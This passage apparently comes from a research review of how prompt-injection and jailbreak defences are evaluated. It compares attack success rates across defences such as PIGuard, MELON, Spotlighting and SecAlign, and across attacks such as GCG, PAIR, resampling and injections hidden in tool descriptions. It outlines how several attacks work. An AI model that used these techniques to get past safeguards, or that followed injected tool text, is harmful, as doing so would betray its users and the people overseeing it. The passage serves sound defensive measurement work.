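The static attack can't distinguish MELON from PIGuard on Gemini, or any of the defences on GPT-5 Mini, where every static ASR was zero even with no defence. The search does distinguish them, but their order depends on the model. Spotlighting is the weakest of the seven defences on Gemini and the strongest on GPT-5 Mini. PIGuard comes first or second on every model, but it cuts the share of ordinary tasks completed on Gemini from 74 to 39 per cent. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the filters would keep their small advantage if tuned to raise an acceptable number of false alarms.

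Even in this common test, the defences may not have faced equally informed attackers. On Llama-3.3 70B, the search reached an ASR of 76 per cent against MELON without any description of how MELON works. With full knowledge of the paper and the code, it reached 95 per cent, which is the figure in the table. Model Armor's ASR on the same model was 82 per cent, so whether MELON looks better or worse than Model Armor depends on how much the attacker knows about MELON. Model Armor is proprietary, so an outsider has no published design to study.

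The competition results are even harder to use for ranking the defences. Participants made 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting, 178 on Prompt Sandwiching and 69 on MELON, but the defences guarded different tasks and people could spend as long as they liked on each. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, 23.8 per cent of submissions succeeded against PromptGuard, and only 9.3 per cent against the same agent without it. PromptGuard is unlikely to have made the agent so much easier to attack. Perhaps people who had found a working text kept submitting shorter versions of it to earn more points.

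The competition shows that the automated search misses attacks. People and the search both attempted 29 of the scenarios. At least one person succeeded on every one of these, while the search succeeded on 69 per cent. This comparison favours the humans, since many people attempted each scenario and the search ran only once. Of the three people who tried all 29 scenarios, one succeeded on 75 per cent and the other two did worse than the search.

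### Static and adaptive attacks under one set-up

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, ran five static and six adaptive attacks on seven defences, all on AgentDojo. They compared the strongest static attack on each defence with the strongest adaptive one. With Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the average of these ASRs over the seven defences rose from 21.7 to 41.8 per cent. With Llama-3.1-8B it rose by 11.5 percentage points. The results for Qwen3-4B were:

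| Defence | Strongest static | Strongest adaptive | Mean of static | Mean of adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaSecAlign | 4.5% | 25.0% | 3.5% | 12.5% |
| PIGuard | 5.7% | 50.0% | 3.3% | 33.8% |
| MELON | 6.0% | 30.0% | 3.9% | 20.8% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 25.5% | 27.5% | 17.1% | 16.3% |
| PromptGuard | 31.2% | 57.5% | 10.3% | 27.9% |
| Data Sentinel | 33.6% | 50.0% | 23.4% | 27.9% |
| Spotlighting | 45.7% | 52.5% | 29.1% | 28.3% |
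| None | 46.2% | 57.5% | 33.3% | 32.1% |

The defences ranked differently under static and adaptive attacks. PIGuard had the lowest mean attack success rate under static attacks and the highest under adaptive ones, and the same happened with Llama-3.1-8B. Prompt Sandwiching moved up to second place, mainly because the other defences got worse. MetaSecAlign stayed at or near the top throughout.

The static figures cover 420 cases, but adaptive attacks are expensive, so He and colleagues ran them on only 40. They chose cases in which a static attack already worked on the undefended agent, which probably accounts for part of the rise from 21.7 to 41.8 per cent. The strongest attack on each defence succeeded in 10 of the 40 cases for MetaSecAlign, 11 for Prompt Sandwiching and 12 for MELON, which is too close to rank them. The figure for PIGuard was 20, a clearer difference. PIGuard also did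 worse than no defence, but the gap means little because it is only 4 successes out of 240 runs.

PIGuard's last place here also conflicts with the common test by Nasr and colleagues, where it did best on three of the four models. Both teams used AgentDojo, and He and colleagues based their search attack on the one in that test. Under the newer version alone, with a budget of 200 queries, PIGuard had an ASR of 50 per cent and Prompt Sandwiching 27.5 per cent. In the earlier test on Gemini, PIGuard had 71 per cent and Prompt Sandwiching 95 per cent. The models, cases and budgets all differed, and any of these could have reversed the order. Replacing static attacks with adaptive ones is therefore not enough to give a stable ranking.

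*A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (Jia, Shao and colleagues, 2025) compared StruQ with a related defence, SecAlign, on the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The developers of both defences had reported attack success rates of 4 per cent or less, but mostly for a single injected instruction to print a fixed phrase. Jia and colleagues used many different injected tasks and two attacks, a handwritten template and a gradient method called GCG. They also adapted both attacks to imitate the markers that StruQ and SecAlign use to separate instructions from data. The figures below are average percentage scores on the injected task, so lower scores are better for the defence.

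| Defence | Template | Template, adapted | GCG | GCG, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StruQ | 3 | 9 | 80 | 100 |
| SecAlign | 6 | 4 | 24 | 46 |
| None | 52 | 31 | 100 | 100 |

Under the template attack, StruQ did better than SecAlign before the adaptation and worse after it. Under GCG, SecAlign did better both times. The pattern was the same on a second test set. The GCG results matter more, because a capable attacker would use the stronger attack, and adapted GCG beat StruQ every time. But GCG is slow, so it was run on only 50 cases in the first set and 25 in the second, where SecAlign failed on 22 (88 per cent). SecAlign also lost more utility on the first set, scoring 48 per cent on ordinary tasks, compared with 54 for StruQ and 65 for the undefended model.

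Adapting the template made it weaker against SecAlign and much weaker against the undefended model. Jia and colleagues suggest that the adapted text, about twice as long, was too much for the model to process well. Adaptive attacks aren't always stronger, so a tester should run both versions.

### Unequal effort, and ways to reduce it

Jia and colleagues also tested two detectors. Attention Tracker caught every injection in the template attack on the first test set, so they built an adaptive attack against it, and it then missed up to 96 per cent of injections. They built no adaptive attack against PromptGuard, which had also caught every injection but had flagged 89 per cent of harmless texts. Comparing only the missed injections, 96 per cent against zero, would make PromptGuard look far better. Researchers have good reason to concentrate on the defences that look most promising, but those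 defences then face the strongest attacks.

Equal effort is hard to define. If an expert spends a week on each defence, a complicated one may take most of the week to understand, leaving less time to attack it. Experts also differ in skill, and the same expert may have a good idea for one defence and none for another. An equal number of queries is easier to enforce, but it leaves out the human work of designing the attack.

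Automated attackers bring comparisons closer to equal tuning. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) object in *AutoDojo* that the attacks by Nasr and colleagues often involved a human, which makes them hard to reproduce or scale. This objection applies to the competition, but less to the search attack, which ran without human guidance. In each of a small, fixed number of rounds, AutoDojo gives a language model the success rate of each earlier injection, and the model guesses what kind of defence is active and writes a new injection. It is not told which defence is in use. On GPT-4o-mini, five of the ten defences tested had kept the ASR of static attacks close to zero. AutoDojo got past four of them, raising the ASR against PIGuard from 0 to 28.0 per cent. It did not get past the fifth, Progent, which restricts what the agent may do.

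Geng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *PIArena*, likewise ran one attack against eight defences, rewriting each failed injection according to whether the defence had detected it or the model had ignored it. They argue that incompatible set-ups have hindered fair comparison. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine configurations against a single automated attacker. The only one to hold was a filter, written in ordinary program code, that checks the model's answers before the user sees them. It had no leaks in 15,000 attacks.

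Like a fixed suite, a shared attacker may suit some defences better than others, and developers may start tuning their defences to it. Nasr and colleagues warn against using automated attacks as a target. Their search had a 71 per cent success rate against PIGuard on Gemini, compared with AutoDojo's 28 per cent on GPT-4o-mini. The models differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that an attacker that is cheap to run can miss many successful attacks.

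People can find some of what it misses. Jia and colleagues ask developers to do their best to adapt attacks to their own defence, which they know better than anyone. But developers also have an interest in the defence surviving, so Nasr and colleagues recommend making it easy for outsiders to attack as well. For example, He and colleagues proposed a defence, RETA, whose ASR on Qwen3-4B was only 7.5 per cent under the strongest of the six adaptive attacks, far lower than for any of the seven other defences. All the defences faced the same attacks, but He and colleagues chose and configured those attacks. They have published the code, so an outsider can run the attacks for longer or design a new one specifically for RETA.

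## Two jailbreak success rates that measured different things

Attackers who get more attempts at each request usually succeed on more requests, so ASRs are hard to compare when the numbers of attempts differ. Chouldechova and colleagues criticise one such comparison from 2023. Huang and colleagues reported an ASR of 89 per cent for their new jailbreak, Generation Exploitation, and 31 per cent for GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), one of the strongest known at the time. Both attacks targeted Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from Meta, and the same classifier judged the responses.

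*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) introduced GCG, the gradient attack that Jia and colleagues ran against StruQ and SecAlign. GCG adds a suffix to the request and repeatedly changes the suffix to make a compliant answer more likely. Generation Exploitation leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model picks its words, such as the temperature (higher means more random), collecting responses under each setting.

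Huang and colleagues ran GCG for 500 steps on each request and generated one response to the resulting prompt. For Generation Exploitation, they generated eight responses under each of 49 settings, or 392 per request. They used a scoring model to select the most promising of the 392, and counted the request as a success if the classifier accepted that response. Chouldechova and colleagues found that applying the classifier to all the responses gives only a slightly higher ASR. Generation Exploitation's 89 per cent is therefore roughly an ASR@392, while GCG's 31 per cent is an ASR@1.

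### What 392 attempts are worth

Suppose each response to a request is a success with probability $p$, independently of the others. As in the rule of three, $K$ responses all fail with probability $(1-p)^K$, so the probability of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^K.$$

With $p = 0.01$, this probability is 1 per cent for one response, 39 per cent for 50 and 98 per cent for 392. An attack that fails 99 times out of 100 on every request would have a higher ASR@392 than the one reported for Generation Exploitation.

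The formula suits repeated sampling under fixed settings, but it doesn't hold for an attack that learns from its failures. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that the success rate changes differently with the number of attempts for near-duplicate prompts, random variations and adaptive attacks.

None of this shows that GCG is the better attack. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer test, in which GCG would count as successful if any response to 392 of the 500 suffixes it produces during a run was a success. That would equalise the number of responses but not the computation. According to *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025), GCG with its default settings needs 256,000 forward passes and 500 backward passes per request before it generates any response to judge.

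Changing the budget can reverse a ranking. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested two attacks on Vicuna, a small open model. DeepInception, which wraps the request in a science-fiction story, had an ASR of 32 per cent with one response per request. An attack that rephrases the request had an ASR of 64 per cent with five separate searches of up to five rounds each. When they allowed DeepInception five responses and cut the rephrasing attack to one search of five rounds, DeepInception's ASR rose to 66 per cent and the rephrasing attack's fell to 16 per cent. The rephrasing attack also had fewer starting points, so the number of responses may not explain the whole change. Nguyen and colleagues ran each version only once.

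### Asking again without an attack

Huang and colleagues concluded that some settings make a model more vulnerable. Chouldechova and colleagues tested this by collecting 49 responses to each of 100 requests under every setting, and they added two higher temperatures. On the 13B model, the ASR@1, the success rate for a single response, stayed near 20 per cent under almost all settings and rose only at the highest temperatures. The ASR@49, which counts a request as a success if any of its 49 responses succeeds, rose steadily with temperature. Most of the apparent vulnerability therefore came from counting any success among many varied responses.

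An average success rate of 20 per cent can come from very different chances for individual requests. Suppose a model always complies with two requests out of ten and never with the other eight. Its ASR@1 and ASR@49 are both 20 per cent. If a higher temperature changes the chances to 92 per cent for the two and 2 per cent for the eight, the ASR@1 is still 20 per cent, but the expected ASR@49 is about 70 per cent. Chouldechova and colleagues saw a similar shift as the temperature rose. The chance of success fell for many requests, but fewer requests had a chance of practically zero.

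If asking repeatedly is this effective, a sophisticated jailbreak should have to do better. *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested 17 jailbreaks on eight models with 160 requests, allowing up to 50 modifications of each prompt. On Llama 2 7B, the best attack was LAA, which makes random changes to a suffix and had a success rate of 88 per cent. The baseline, one response to each unmodified request, was 31 per cent. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 responses to each of the same requests at temperature 2.0, with no jailbreak, and got 83 per cent.

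The two figures come from different judges. Chu and colleagues used GPT-4, and Chouldechova and colleagues used the classifier from the 2023 study, though they expected the two judges to agree on most responses. However, the original results contain a similar comparison under one judge. Generation Exploitation, one of the 17 attacks, generated 50 responses per request under varied settings and reached a 72 per cent success rate on Llama 2. Of the other attacks, only LAA exceeded 58 per cent.

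A later experiment suggests that 83 per cent may be too high. Nguyen and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B 50 unmodified requests at a more ordinary temperature of 0.8. With one response per request, the ASR was zero under all three of their automated judges. With 100 responses per request, it was 80 per cent according to the classifier from the 2023 study, but only 50 per cent according to a language model with detailed scoring instructions. An informal check by hand gave about 42 per cent, and some of the responses that had been counted as successes were incoherent. Mistaken successes accumulate over many attempts just as real ones do. Plain resampling may therefore succeed much less often than the best jailbreak, but 42 per cent is still far above the zero measured with one response.

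### The quantity behind the rate

Chouldechova and colleagues compare the 2023 case to a medical study that reports two-year survival for a new treatment and three-year survival for the usual one. Even if both figures were accurate and the samples large, nobody would know which treatment was better. The same is true of ASRs, which are only evidence about the estimands people want to compare.

To say exactly what an ASR estimates, they define a threat model with three parts. A success criterion $s$ determines which responses really count as undesirable. A distribution $D$ of attack goals describes the requests that matter, of which the test set is a sample. The conditions cover everything else that governs the attack, including the attacker's knowledge and resources. The tester must also choose how to combine several attempts at one goal. If $L(P)_k$ is the model's $k$th response to request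 $P$, the estimands for one response and for $K$ responses are

$$\alpha_1 = \Pr_{P \sim D}\big[s(L(P)_1) = 1\big], \qquad \alpha_K = \Pr_{P \sim D}\Big[\max_{k \le K} s(L(P)_k) = 1\Big].$$

Two ASRs are then comparable if they meet two requirements. The first is conceptual coherence: the difference between the two estimands would have to support the claim that someone wants to make. Comparing $\alpha_1$ for one attack with $\alpha_{392}$ for another fails this requirement, however large the sample. The second is measurement validity, which requires the test to estimate those quantities accurately. The requests have to represent $D$, and the judge has to agree closely enough with $s$. *AI Red Teaming Through the Lens of Measurement Theory*, an earlier workshop paper by the same group (2024), argued more strongly that ASRs generally should not be compared across time, settings or systems.

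The name of a published metric often doesn't identify the quantity being estimated. Chu and colleagues and the paper on GPTFuzzer, another jailbreak, both report a "top-1" attack success rate (ASR). In the GPTFuzzer paper, this is the success rate of the single best template across all requests. Chu and colleagues allow a different prompt for each request, which can give a much higher rate.

The attack success rate also depends on the details of the test conditions. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG on Llama 3.1 8B with several reasonable choices of prompt format, numerical precision and permitted characters, and the rate ranged from 71 to 85 per cent. It was 47 per cent when they left out the system message, which gives the model its standing instructions.

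Even an identical procedure can produce an invalid comparison. If developers trained one system on the test requests, its ASR will probably be lower than on new requests of the same kind, so a system that wasn't trained on them will look worse than it should. Beyer and colleagues found this effect in a model trained to resist attacks, and they recommend using different requests for training and testing.

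### The same mismatch between defences

Suppose that any response from a model with defence A is a success for the attacker with probability 3 per cent, and with defence B the figure is 1 per cent. The formula gives these ASRs:

| | ASR@1 | ASR@50 |
|---|---|---|
| Defence A | 3% | 78% |
| Defence B | 1% | 39% |

B is better in both columns. But if A's developers report ASR@1 and B's developers report ASR@50, readers will see 3 per cent for A and 39 per cent for B.

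In practice, two success rates can easily measure different things. According to Beyer and colleagues, most researchers still generate the target model's responses without randomness, and many attacks test only one final prompt. Other attacks judge every response until one succeeds. They argue that researchers must distinguish between these set-ups, and that a defended model can look safe when its responses are deterministic but still produce harmful text fairly often when they are random.

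The number of responses a test needs is less clear. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) estimates that judging prompts safe or unsafe from a single response misclassifies 7.6 per cent of them. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) found that about three responses per prompt revealed most of the vulnerability that larger samples did. But three responses would be far too few to find the kind of failure that 392 attempts expose. If $p = 0.01$, three responses have only a 3 per cent chance of including a success.

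The right number of attempts to test depends on how many a real attacker would get before the provider noticed, which the tester may not know. *EvalSafetyGap* therefore recommends reporting results for several budgets, chosen before the test so that nobody can pick a flattering one afterwards. Nguyen and colleagues add that each attack needs a baseline with the same number of responses to the unmodified request. For a defence, that means running the baseline with and without it. Otherwise the tester can't tell whether the defence stops the jailbreak or only makes the model refuse more consistently.

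### Requests that break no rule

Chu and colleagues wrote their 160 requests, ten for each of 16 categories of forbidden use, and two people reviewed every request. The team reported that jailbreaks on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 succeeded most often in the political activities category, with an attack success rate above 80 per cent, even though OpenAI's policy explicitly forbade such uses.

Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten political requests with the policy that was probably in force at the time. Complying with one would clearly have broken the policy, seven were borderline, and two were clearly harmless. Many ask whether the model *can* do something and leave out the details needed to do it. One asks for help with many social media posts for "my political campaign" without saying what the campaign is about, and Llama 3 responded by asking for more information. The adult content category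 includes a question about how to use dating apps successfully.

The baseline results show how much this could distort a comparison of defences. Averaged over the eight models, the ASR without any attack was 41 per cent, ranging from 6 per cent for hate and harassment to 94 per cent for AI usage disclosure. Six of the 16 categories, including political activities and adult content, account for about 77 per cent of all baseline successes. A defence that refused everything in those six would cut the baseline from 41 to about 9 per cent, while one that refused every request about malware, terrorism and physical harm would cut it only to about 39 per cent. Chouldechova and colleagues published a full audit of only one category, so some requests in the six may be harmful. But on this test set, most of a defence's measured improvement could come from refusing questions it ought to answer.

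A high rate in one category also doesn't show that a model is especially weak there, because nobody has matched the difficulty of the requests across categories. Chouldechova and colleagues think comparing categories makes sense if $D$ is the distribution of harmful requests that users send. The difference would then show where the deployed system misbehaves more often.

Disagreements about policy affect other test sets too. AdvBench, which came with GCG and is still widely used, contains questions about drugs that are illegal only in some places. Beyer and colleagues recommend keeping only requests that most developers would want their models to refuse.

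### An attacker who chooses the attack

Chouldechova and colleagues do not apply their requirements to all red teaming. Many testers are looking for examples of failures, including kinds nobody had thought of, and do not need a success rate.

For those who do want a rate, a well-defined estimand can still be the wrong one. Chu and colleagues ran 12 of their attacks on all eight models, and an average over those 12 is perfectly well defined. But as with image classifiers, a plain mean treats the attacker as choosing at random, and one who knows the published results would pick the strongest attack:

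| Model | Mean ASR over 12 attacks | Highest ASR | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 60% | 80% | PAIR |
| Llama 2 7B | 29% | 88% | LAA |
| Llama 3 8B | 24% | 88% | LAA |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20% | 55% | LAA |

By mean ASR, GPT-4 is by far the least safe of the four. By highest ASR, it is slightly safer than Llama 2 and Llama 3, although a gap of 8 points on 160 requests is too small to be sure. Llama 3.1 is only 4 points better than Llama 3 on the mean but 33 points better against the strongest attack. Llama 3's mean is lower than its baseline of 39 per cent because several old jailbreak templates make it refuse requests that it would otherwise answer. Those templates make Llama 3 look safer on average, although no sensible attacker would use them on it.

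The framework can represent an attacker who chooses among attacks. The tester lists the attacks and scores the most successful one, chosen either once for the whole test set or separately for each request, as in the per-input scoring of image classifiers. Chouldechova and colleagues define estimands for both. For Llama 3, choosing separately for each request would give an ASR of at least 88 per cent.

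But the maximum covers only the attacks on the list. R2D2, a defence that trains a model against GCG, is fairly robust to other attacks that try to force a particular opening to the response. Beyer and colleagues point out that it remains vulnerable to PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request. A tester who tried only attacks like GCG could match the budgets, check every request and judgement, and still report a low ASR for a defence that PAIR can break.

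## Thirty jailbreaks on ten models, and injections through two channels

Testers whose suite lacks attacks like PAIR won't discover that PAIR breaks R2D2. New kinds of jailbreak keep appearing, and to add one to a benchmark, an engineer normally has to read the paper, write the code and check that it works as well as reported. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used language models to do this work. They reproduced 30 published jailbreaks, taking an average of 28 minutes each, and ran all of them on the same ten models.

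### From papers to running code

The system uses three models. A planner turns the paper into a detailed specification, a coder writes the attack, and an auditor compares the code with the specification line by line and sends the code back for correction if anything is missing or different. For 22 of the attacks, the models could also consult the original code. The system then runs the attack on the target model used in the paper, with the same judge where possible, and compares the ASR with the published one.

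On average, the reproduced ASR was 0.26 percentage points above the published one, but gaps in opposite directions cancel in this average. Individual results ranged from 16 points below the published figure to 20 above it, and the typical gap was nearly 6 points. If an attack fell more than 10 points short, a longer-running agent looked for the mistake and tried to fix it. It did not do this for attacks that overshot by as much. This step raised the six weakest reproductions by 8.6 points on average. Without it, the reproduced ASR would have averaged one to two points below the published one.

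When comparing defences, reproducing an attack too weakly does more damage than reproducing it too strongly, because a weak reproduction makes every defence look better. Fang and colleagues reproduced five attacks both with and without the original code. The mean ASR was 86.3 per cent with the code and 66.5 per cent without it, and the difference for one attack, GTA, was 48.6 points. A tester who rebuilds an attack from the paper alone may therefore conclude that a defence stopped it when it failed because of the tester's own code.

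### Uneven results behind the averages

For the main comparison, every attack ran on requests from AdvBench, with GPT-4o as the judge. Each attack kept the settings from its own paper, so their budgets differed, and PAIR and GTA used far more text per request than most. The results are therefore more reliable for comparing models than for comparing attacks. The models had no added defences, but similar problems arise when comparing defences.

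GPT-5.1 had a mean ASR of 29.5 per cent over the 30 attacks. Six attacks never succeeded on it, but the two variants of an attack called JAIL-CON succeeded on 94 and 90 per cent of requests. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model also from OpenAI, had a mean ASR of 9.13 per cent, and half of the attacks never succeeded on it. But an attack called Mousetrap succeeded on 82 per cent of requests, so the mean is a poor guide to the danger from an attacker who knows which attacks work.

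GPT-OSS-120B looks much safer than GPT-5.1 on mean ASR, and it resisted the stronger JAIL-CON variant completely, but GPT-5.1 is safer under Mousetrap. Mousetrap is one of five attacks that generate many random variants of a prompt. GPT-5.1's ASRs for those five average 50.9 per cent, so they sum to about 254.5 points. The two JAIL-CON variants account for 184 of those points, which leaves about 70 for the other three attacks together. Mousetrap's ASR on GPT-5.1 therefore cannot have been much above 70 per cent.

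### Variants of one attack

An attack with a single name can have many settings. PAIR, for example, comes with three sets of instructions for the model that rewrites the request, and the tester chooses how many rounds of rewriting to allow. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, propose that researchers report the ASR for every variant they ran, along with a variant sensitivity measure (VSM):

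$$\mathrm{VSM} = \frac{\text{Best ASR} - \text{Mean ASR}}{\text{Best ASR}}.$$

The best and the mean are both taken over the variants tested. VSM is 0 if all variants do equally well, and close to 1 if one works and the rest hardly ever do. In their example, one attack has a reported ASR of 80 per cent and a VSM of 0.8, and another has 50 per cent and 0.2. Since the mean equals the best ASR times $(1 - \mathrm{VSM})$, the means are 16 and 40 per cent:

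| | Best ASR | VSM | Mean ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attack | 80% | 0.8 | 16% |
| Second attack | 50% | 0.2 | 40% |

The first attack is stronger if the attacker uses the best variant, and the second is stronger if the attacker picks a variant at random. An attacker who can read the paper will use the best variant, and Maple and colleagues accept that the best ASR correctly describes the strongest single setting. The VSM is more useful as a warning to testers, because someone who tries only one variant of the first attack on a new defence could easily pick one that hardly works on anything.

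The VSM depends heavily on which variants are included. Maple and colleagues ran PAIR on Mistral-7B, a small open model, with three sets of instructions and one, two or three rounds. The best ASR was 69 per cent and the mean over all nine combinations was 39.7 per cent, giving a VSM of 0.425. But the number of rounds is part of the attacker's budget. Among the three variants with three rounds, the mean was 59 per cent, so the VSM was only 0.14.

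The paper's second attack, bijection learning, teaches the model a cipher and then sends the request in it. Over 36 variants on the same model, the best ASR was 81 per cent and the mean was 15.9 per cent, giving a VSM of 0.80. By the paper's definition, the best variant leaves all 26 letters unchanged, so it hardly uses a cipher. Among the six variants with that setting, the VSM is 0.19. Most of the 0.80 therefore comes from averaging in cipher variants that this model mostly failed to follow or refused to answer.

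A low VSM does not show that a defence is good either. If ten variants of an attack each have an ASR of 50 per cent against defence A, A's VSM is 0. If one of those variants has an ASR of 50 per cent against defence B and the other nine never succeed, B's VSM is 0.9, although B is at least as good as A against every variant.

Maple and colleagues' other measure, union coverage, is more informative for comparing defences. It is the share of requests on which at least one variant succeeded, the language-model counterpart of AutoAttack's per-image scoring. For PAIR with three rounds on Mistral-7B, it was 88 per cent, compared with 69 for the best variant. But trying three variants triples the number of attempts, and running the best variant three times might have produced part of the gain.

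### The same injection in two places

For prompt injections, the tester also has to decide where the attacker's text enters the system. An AI agent reads a tool's description before using the tool and reads the output afterwards, and an attacker who controls the tool can put instructions in either. Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, tested 13 models on AgentDojo with the same text injected into the output or the description.

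Averaged over AgentDojo's four groups of tasks, Gemini 3 Flash had an ASR of 8.8 per cent when the injection was in the output and 74.6 per cent when it was in the description. GPT-4.1 had ASRs of 54.9 and 6.8 per cent respectively. Of the 78 pairs of models, 35 changed order between the two channels. About 39 changes would be expected if the two rankings were unrelated, so for this injection a model's rank on one channel barely predicted its rank on the other.

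The effect on absolute risk was less consistent across models. Testing only tool outputs understated the higher of a model's two ASRs by 9.1 points on average, but the median was 1.4, because Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 accounted for most of the average. Sakib and colleagues also used one main injected text, so another text might produce different rankings. That text wasn't their strongest, since removing any of four parts raised the ASR in a smaller test on tool descriptions, in one case from 42.2 to 58.3 per cent.

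They then tried three defences with three models on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Utility is the share of ordinary tasks completed without an attack.

| Defence | ASR, tool output | ASR, tool description | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.1% | 51.1% | 64.6% |
| Repeating the user's prompt | 10.4% | 54.6% | 72.9% |
| Spotlighting | 17.4% | 53.9% | 68.8% |
| Tool filter | 0.0% | 0.0% | 27.1% |

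A test with injections only in tool outputs would show that repeating the prompt stops more than two-fifths of the attacks that otherwise succeed. But repeating the prompt gave no protection against injections in tool descriptions, where the attack success rate rose from 51.1 to 54.6 per cent, a change small enough to be chance. Sakib and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that the model reads tool descriptions before it starts work, whereas repeating the prompt mainly affects text that arrives while the agent is working. They say the same of Spotlighting, which adaptive attacks had already defeated.

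The tool filter stopped every attack on both channels by withholding tools from the agent, but the agent completed fewer than half as many tasks as it did with no defence.

### When one defence is better on every measure

A comparison therefore needs each defence's profile, meaning its ASR under every attack in the suite, together with its utility. Write $\mathrm{ASR}_i(A)$ for the ASR of attack $i$ against defence $A$, and $U(A)$ for its utility. Defence $A$ dominates defence $B$ if

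$$\mathrm{ASR}_i(A) \le \mathrm{ASR}_i(B) \ \text{ for every attack } i, \qquad U(A) \ge U(B),$$

and at least one of these inequalities is strict. If $A$ dominates $B$, no weighting of the attacks can make $B$'s mean ASR lower than $A$'s, and no view of how much safety is worth in lost utility can favour $B$. The result still covers only the attacks in the suite, and an attack tuned to $A$ could overturn it.

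No row in the table above dominates another. Repeating the prompt beats Spotlighting on tool outputs and utility but is 0.7 points worse on tool descriptions. A gap that small could easily be due to chance, so it is reasonable to treat the two as tied on that measure and, on this evidence, to prefer repeating the prompt.

*Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI* (2026) reports an ASR of zero for two jailbreak defences, Goal Prioritization and Erase-and-Check. Erase-and-Check refused 46.8 per cent of harmless requests, compared with 17.6 per cent for Goal Prioritization, which also had higher overall accuracy. Two other defences also reached zero, but they refused every harmless request. The undefended model's ASR in this test was only 2.51 per cent, so the defences differed mostly in utility.

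Dominance becomes rarer as the number of measures grows. If each of three independent measures were equally likely to favour either defence, one defence would dominate the other a quarter of the time. With 30 attacks and a utility score, it would happen about once in a billion comparisons. Real attacks are not independent, and a large difference in robustness can show up under nearly every attack. In the *Jailbreak Foundry* results, GPT-OSS-120B had a lower ASR than GPT-3.5-Turbo under at least 26 of the 30 attacks. But two good defences will usually each be better on at least one measure.

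The choice then depends on how much harm a successful attack does. Suppose that one session in 100 involves an injection in a tool description. Over 100 sessions, at the rates in the table, the agent with the tool filter completes about 46 fewer tasks than the agent with the repeated prompt, and the filter prevents 0.55 successful attacks on average. The filter is worth using only if one successful attack does more harm than failing to complete about 84 tasks. If the injections are in tool outputs instead, that rises to about 440 tasks, because repeating the prompt already stops some of them. Losing either number of tasks to prevent one attack might be acceptable for an agent that can make bank transfers, but probably not for one that books meeting rooms.

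Evaluations also have to measure utility as carefully as safety. *Blind, Not Weak* (2026) examines defences for models that read images, and applies the same correction for multiple comparisons to harmless requests as to attacks. One component of the defences, which screens a request a second time, raised wrongful refusals by 1 to 27.5 points. It was also the only component with a safety benefit that remained statistically significant after the correction. If the paper had corrected only the safety results, an increase in wrongful refusals would have been easier to establish than a safety benefit, and the apparent trade-off might have come from the unequal standards.

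### Who chooses the suite

If one defence dominates another, reweighting the attacks in the suite can't reverse their order. Otherwise, the choice of suite can affect which defence wins. With the success rates in the table above, repeating the prompt lowers the mean ASR from 21.4 to 14.8 per cent on a suite of nine attacks through tool outputs and one through tool descriptions. On a suite of nine attacks through descriptions and one through outputs, it raises the mean from 47.8 to 50.2 per cent. This can happen even when the attacks are chosen honestly, because researchers have published more attacks of some kinds than of others.

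The 30 attacks in *Jailbreak Foundry* come from 26 papers, four of which contributed two variants each. JAIL-CON's two variants strongly affect one comparison between GPT-5.1 and GPT-4. Under attacks that use the model's responses to improve the prompt, GPT-5.1 was far safer, with a mean ASR of 26.8 per cent against GPT-4's 71.5. Under the five attacks that generate random variants, GPT-5.1 looked slightly worse, at 50.9 per cent against 45.0. Without the two JAIL-CON variants, GPT-5.1's mean over the remaining three would be about 23.5 per cent. GPT-4's mean would also change, so it's unclear which model would then have the lower mean.

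One remedy is to make similar attacks share a weight. *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (2025) develops such weights for benchmarks in general, so that adding a near-copy of a task has little effect on the total. Someone still has to choose how to measure similarity. JAIL-CON's variants come from one paper and have similar success rates on GPT-5.1, but two attacks with very different wording may exploit the same weakness. A worst-case score avoids this problem because a copy of an attack adds little to the maximum, but the score depends on whether the suite contains the attack that works best on each defence.

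Choosing attacks by their strength introduces another bias. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) started with 19 attacks and 15 defences, and tested the attacks on undefended models to select five representative ones. The paper acknowledges that this may miss attacks that work well only against a particular defence. But choosing attacks for that reason could look like cherry-picking, and running every attack on every defence required too many resources. No defence was best in all respects.

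A public suite also becomes less informative once developers train on it. Training on known attacks is a reasonable way to build a defence, but developers then have to test it on different ones. *How Jailbreak Attacks Inform Safety Alignment* (2026) builds defences from selected public attacks and measures their robustness on attacks held out of the training. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) takes a similar approach to classifiers that detect malicious prompts, holding out one public dataset at a time. Of its 17 datasets, six contain only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones. A classifier could label every prompt in those eleven correctly just by recognising the source, and still fail on a dataset it had never seen.

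Near-duplicates can spoil this kind of test too. A developer who trained on one JAIL-CON variant and held out the other would probably measure a low ASR on the held-out one, but that would be weak evidence about attacks of a different kind. Holding out both variants, or every attack of that type, would be a harder test.

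## Predicting attack success after many attempts

Few testers can make as many attempts as a determined attacker might. With 159 requests and 10,000 attempts at each, a test needs about 1.6 million responses for every defence in the comparison. If success rises with the number of attempts in a regular way, a tester can make a few attempts at each request and predict the success rate after many more.

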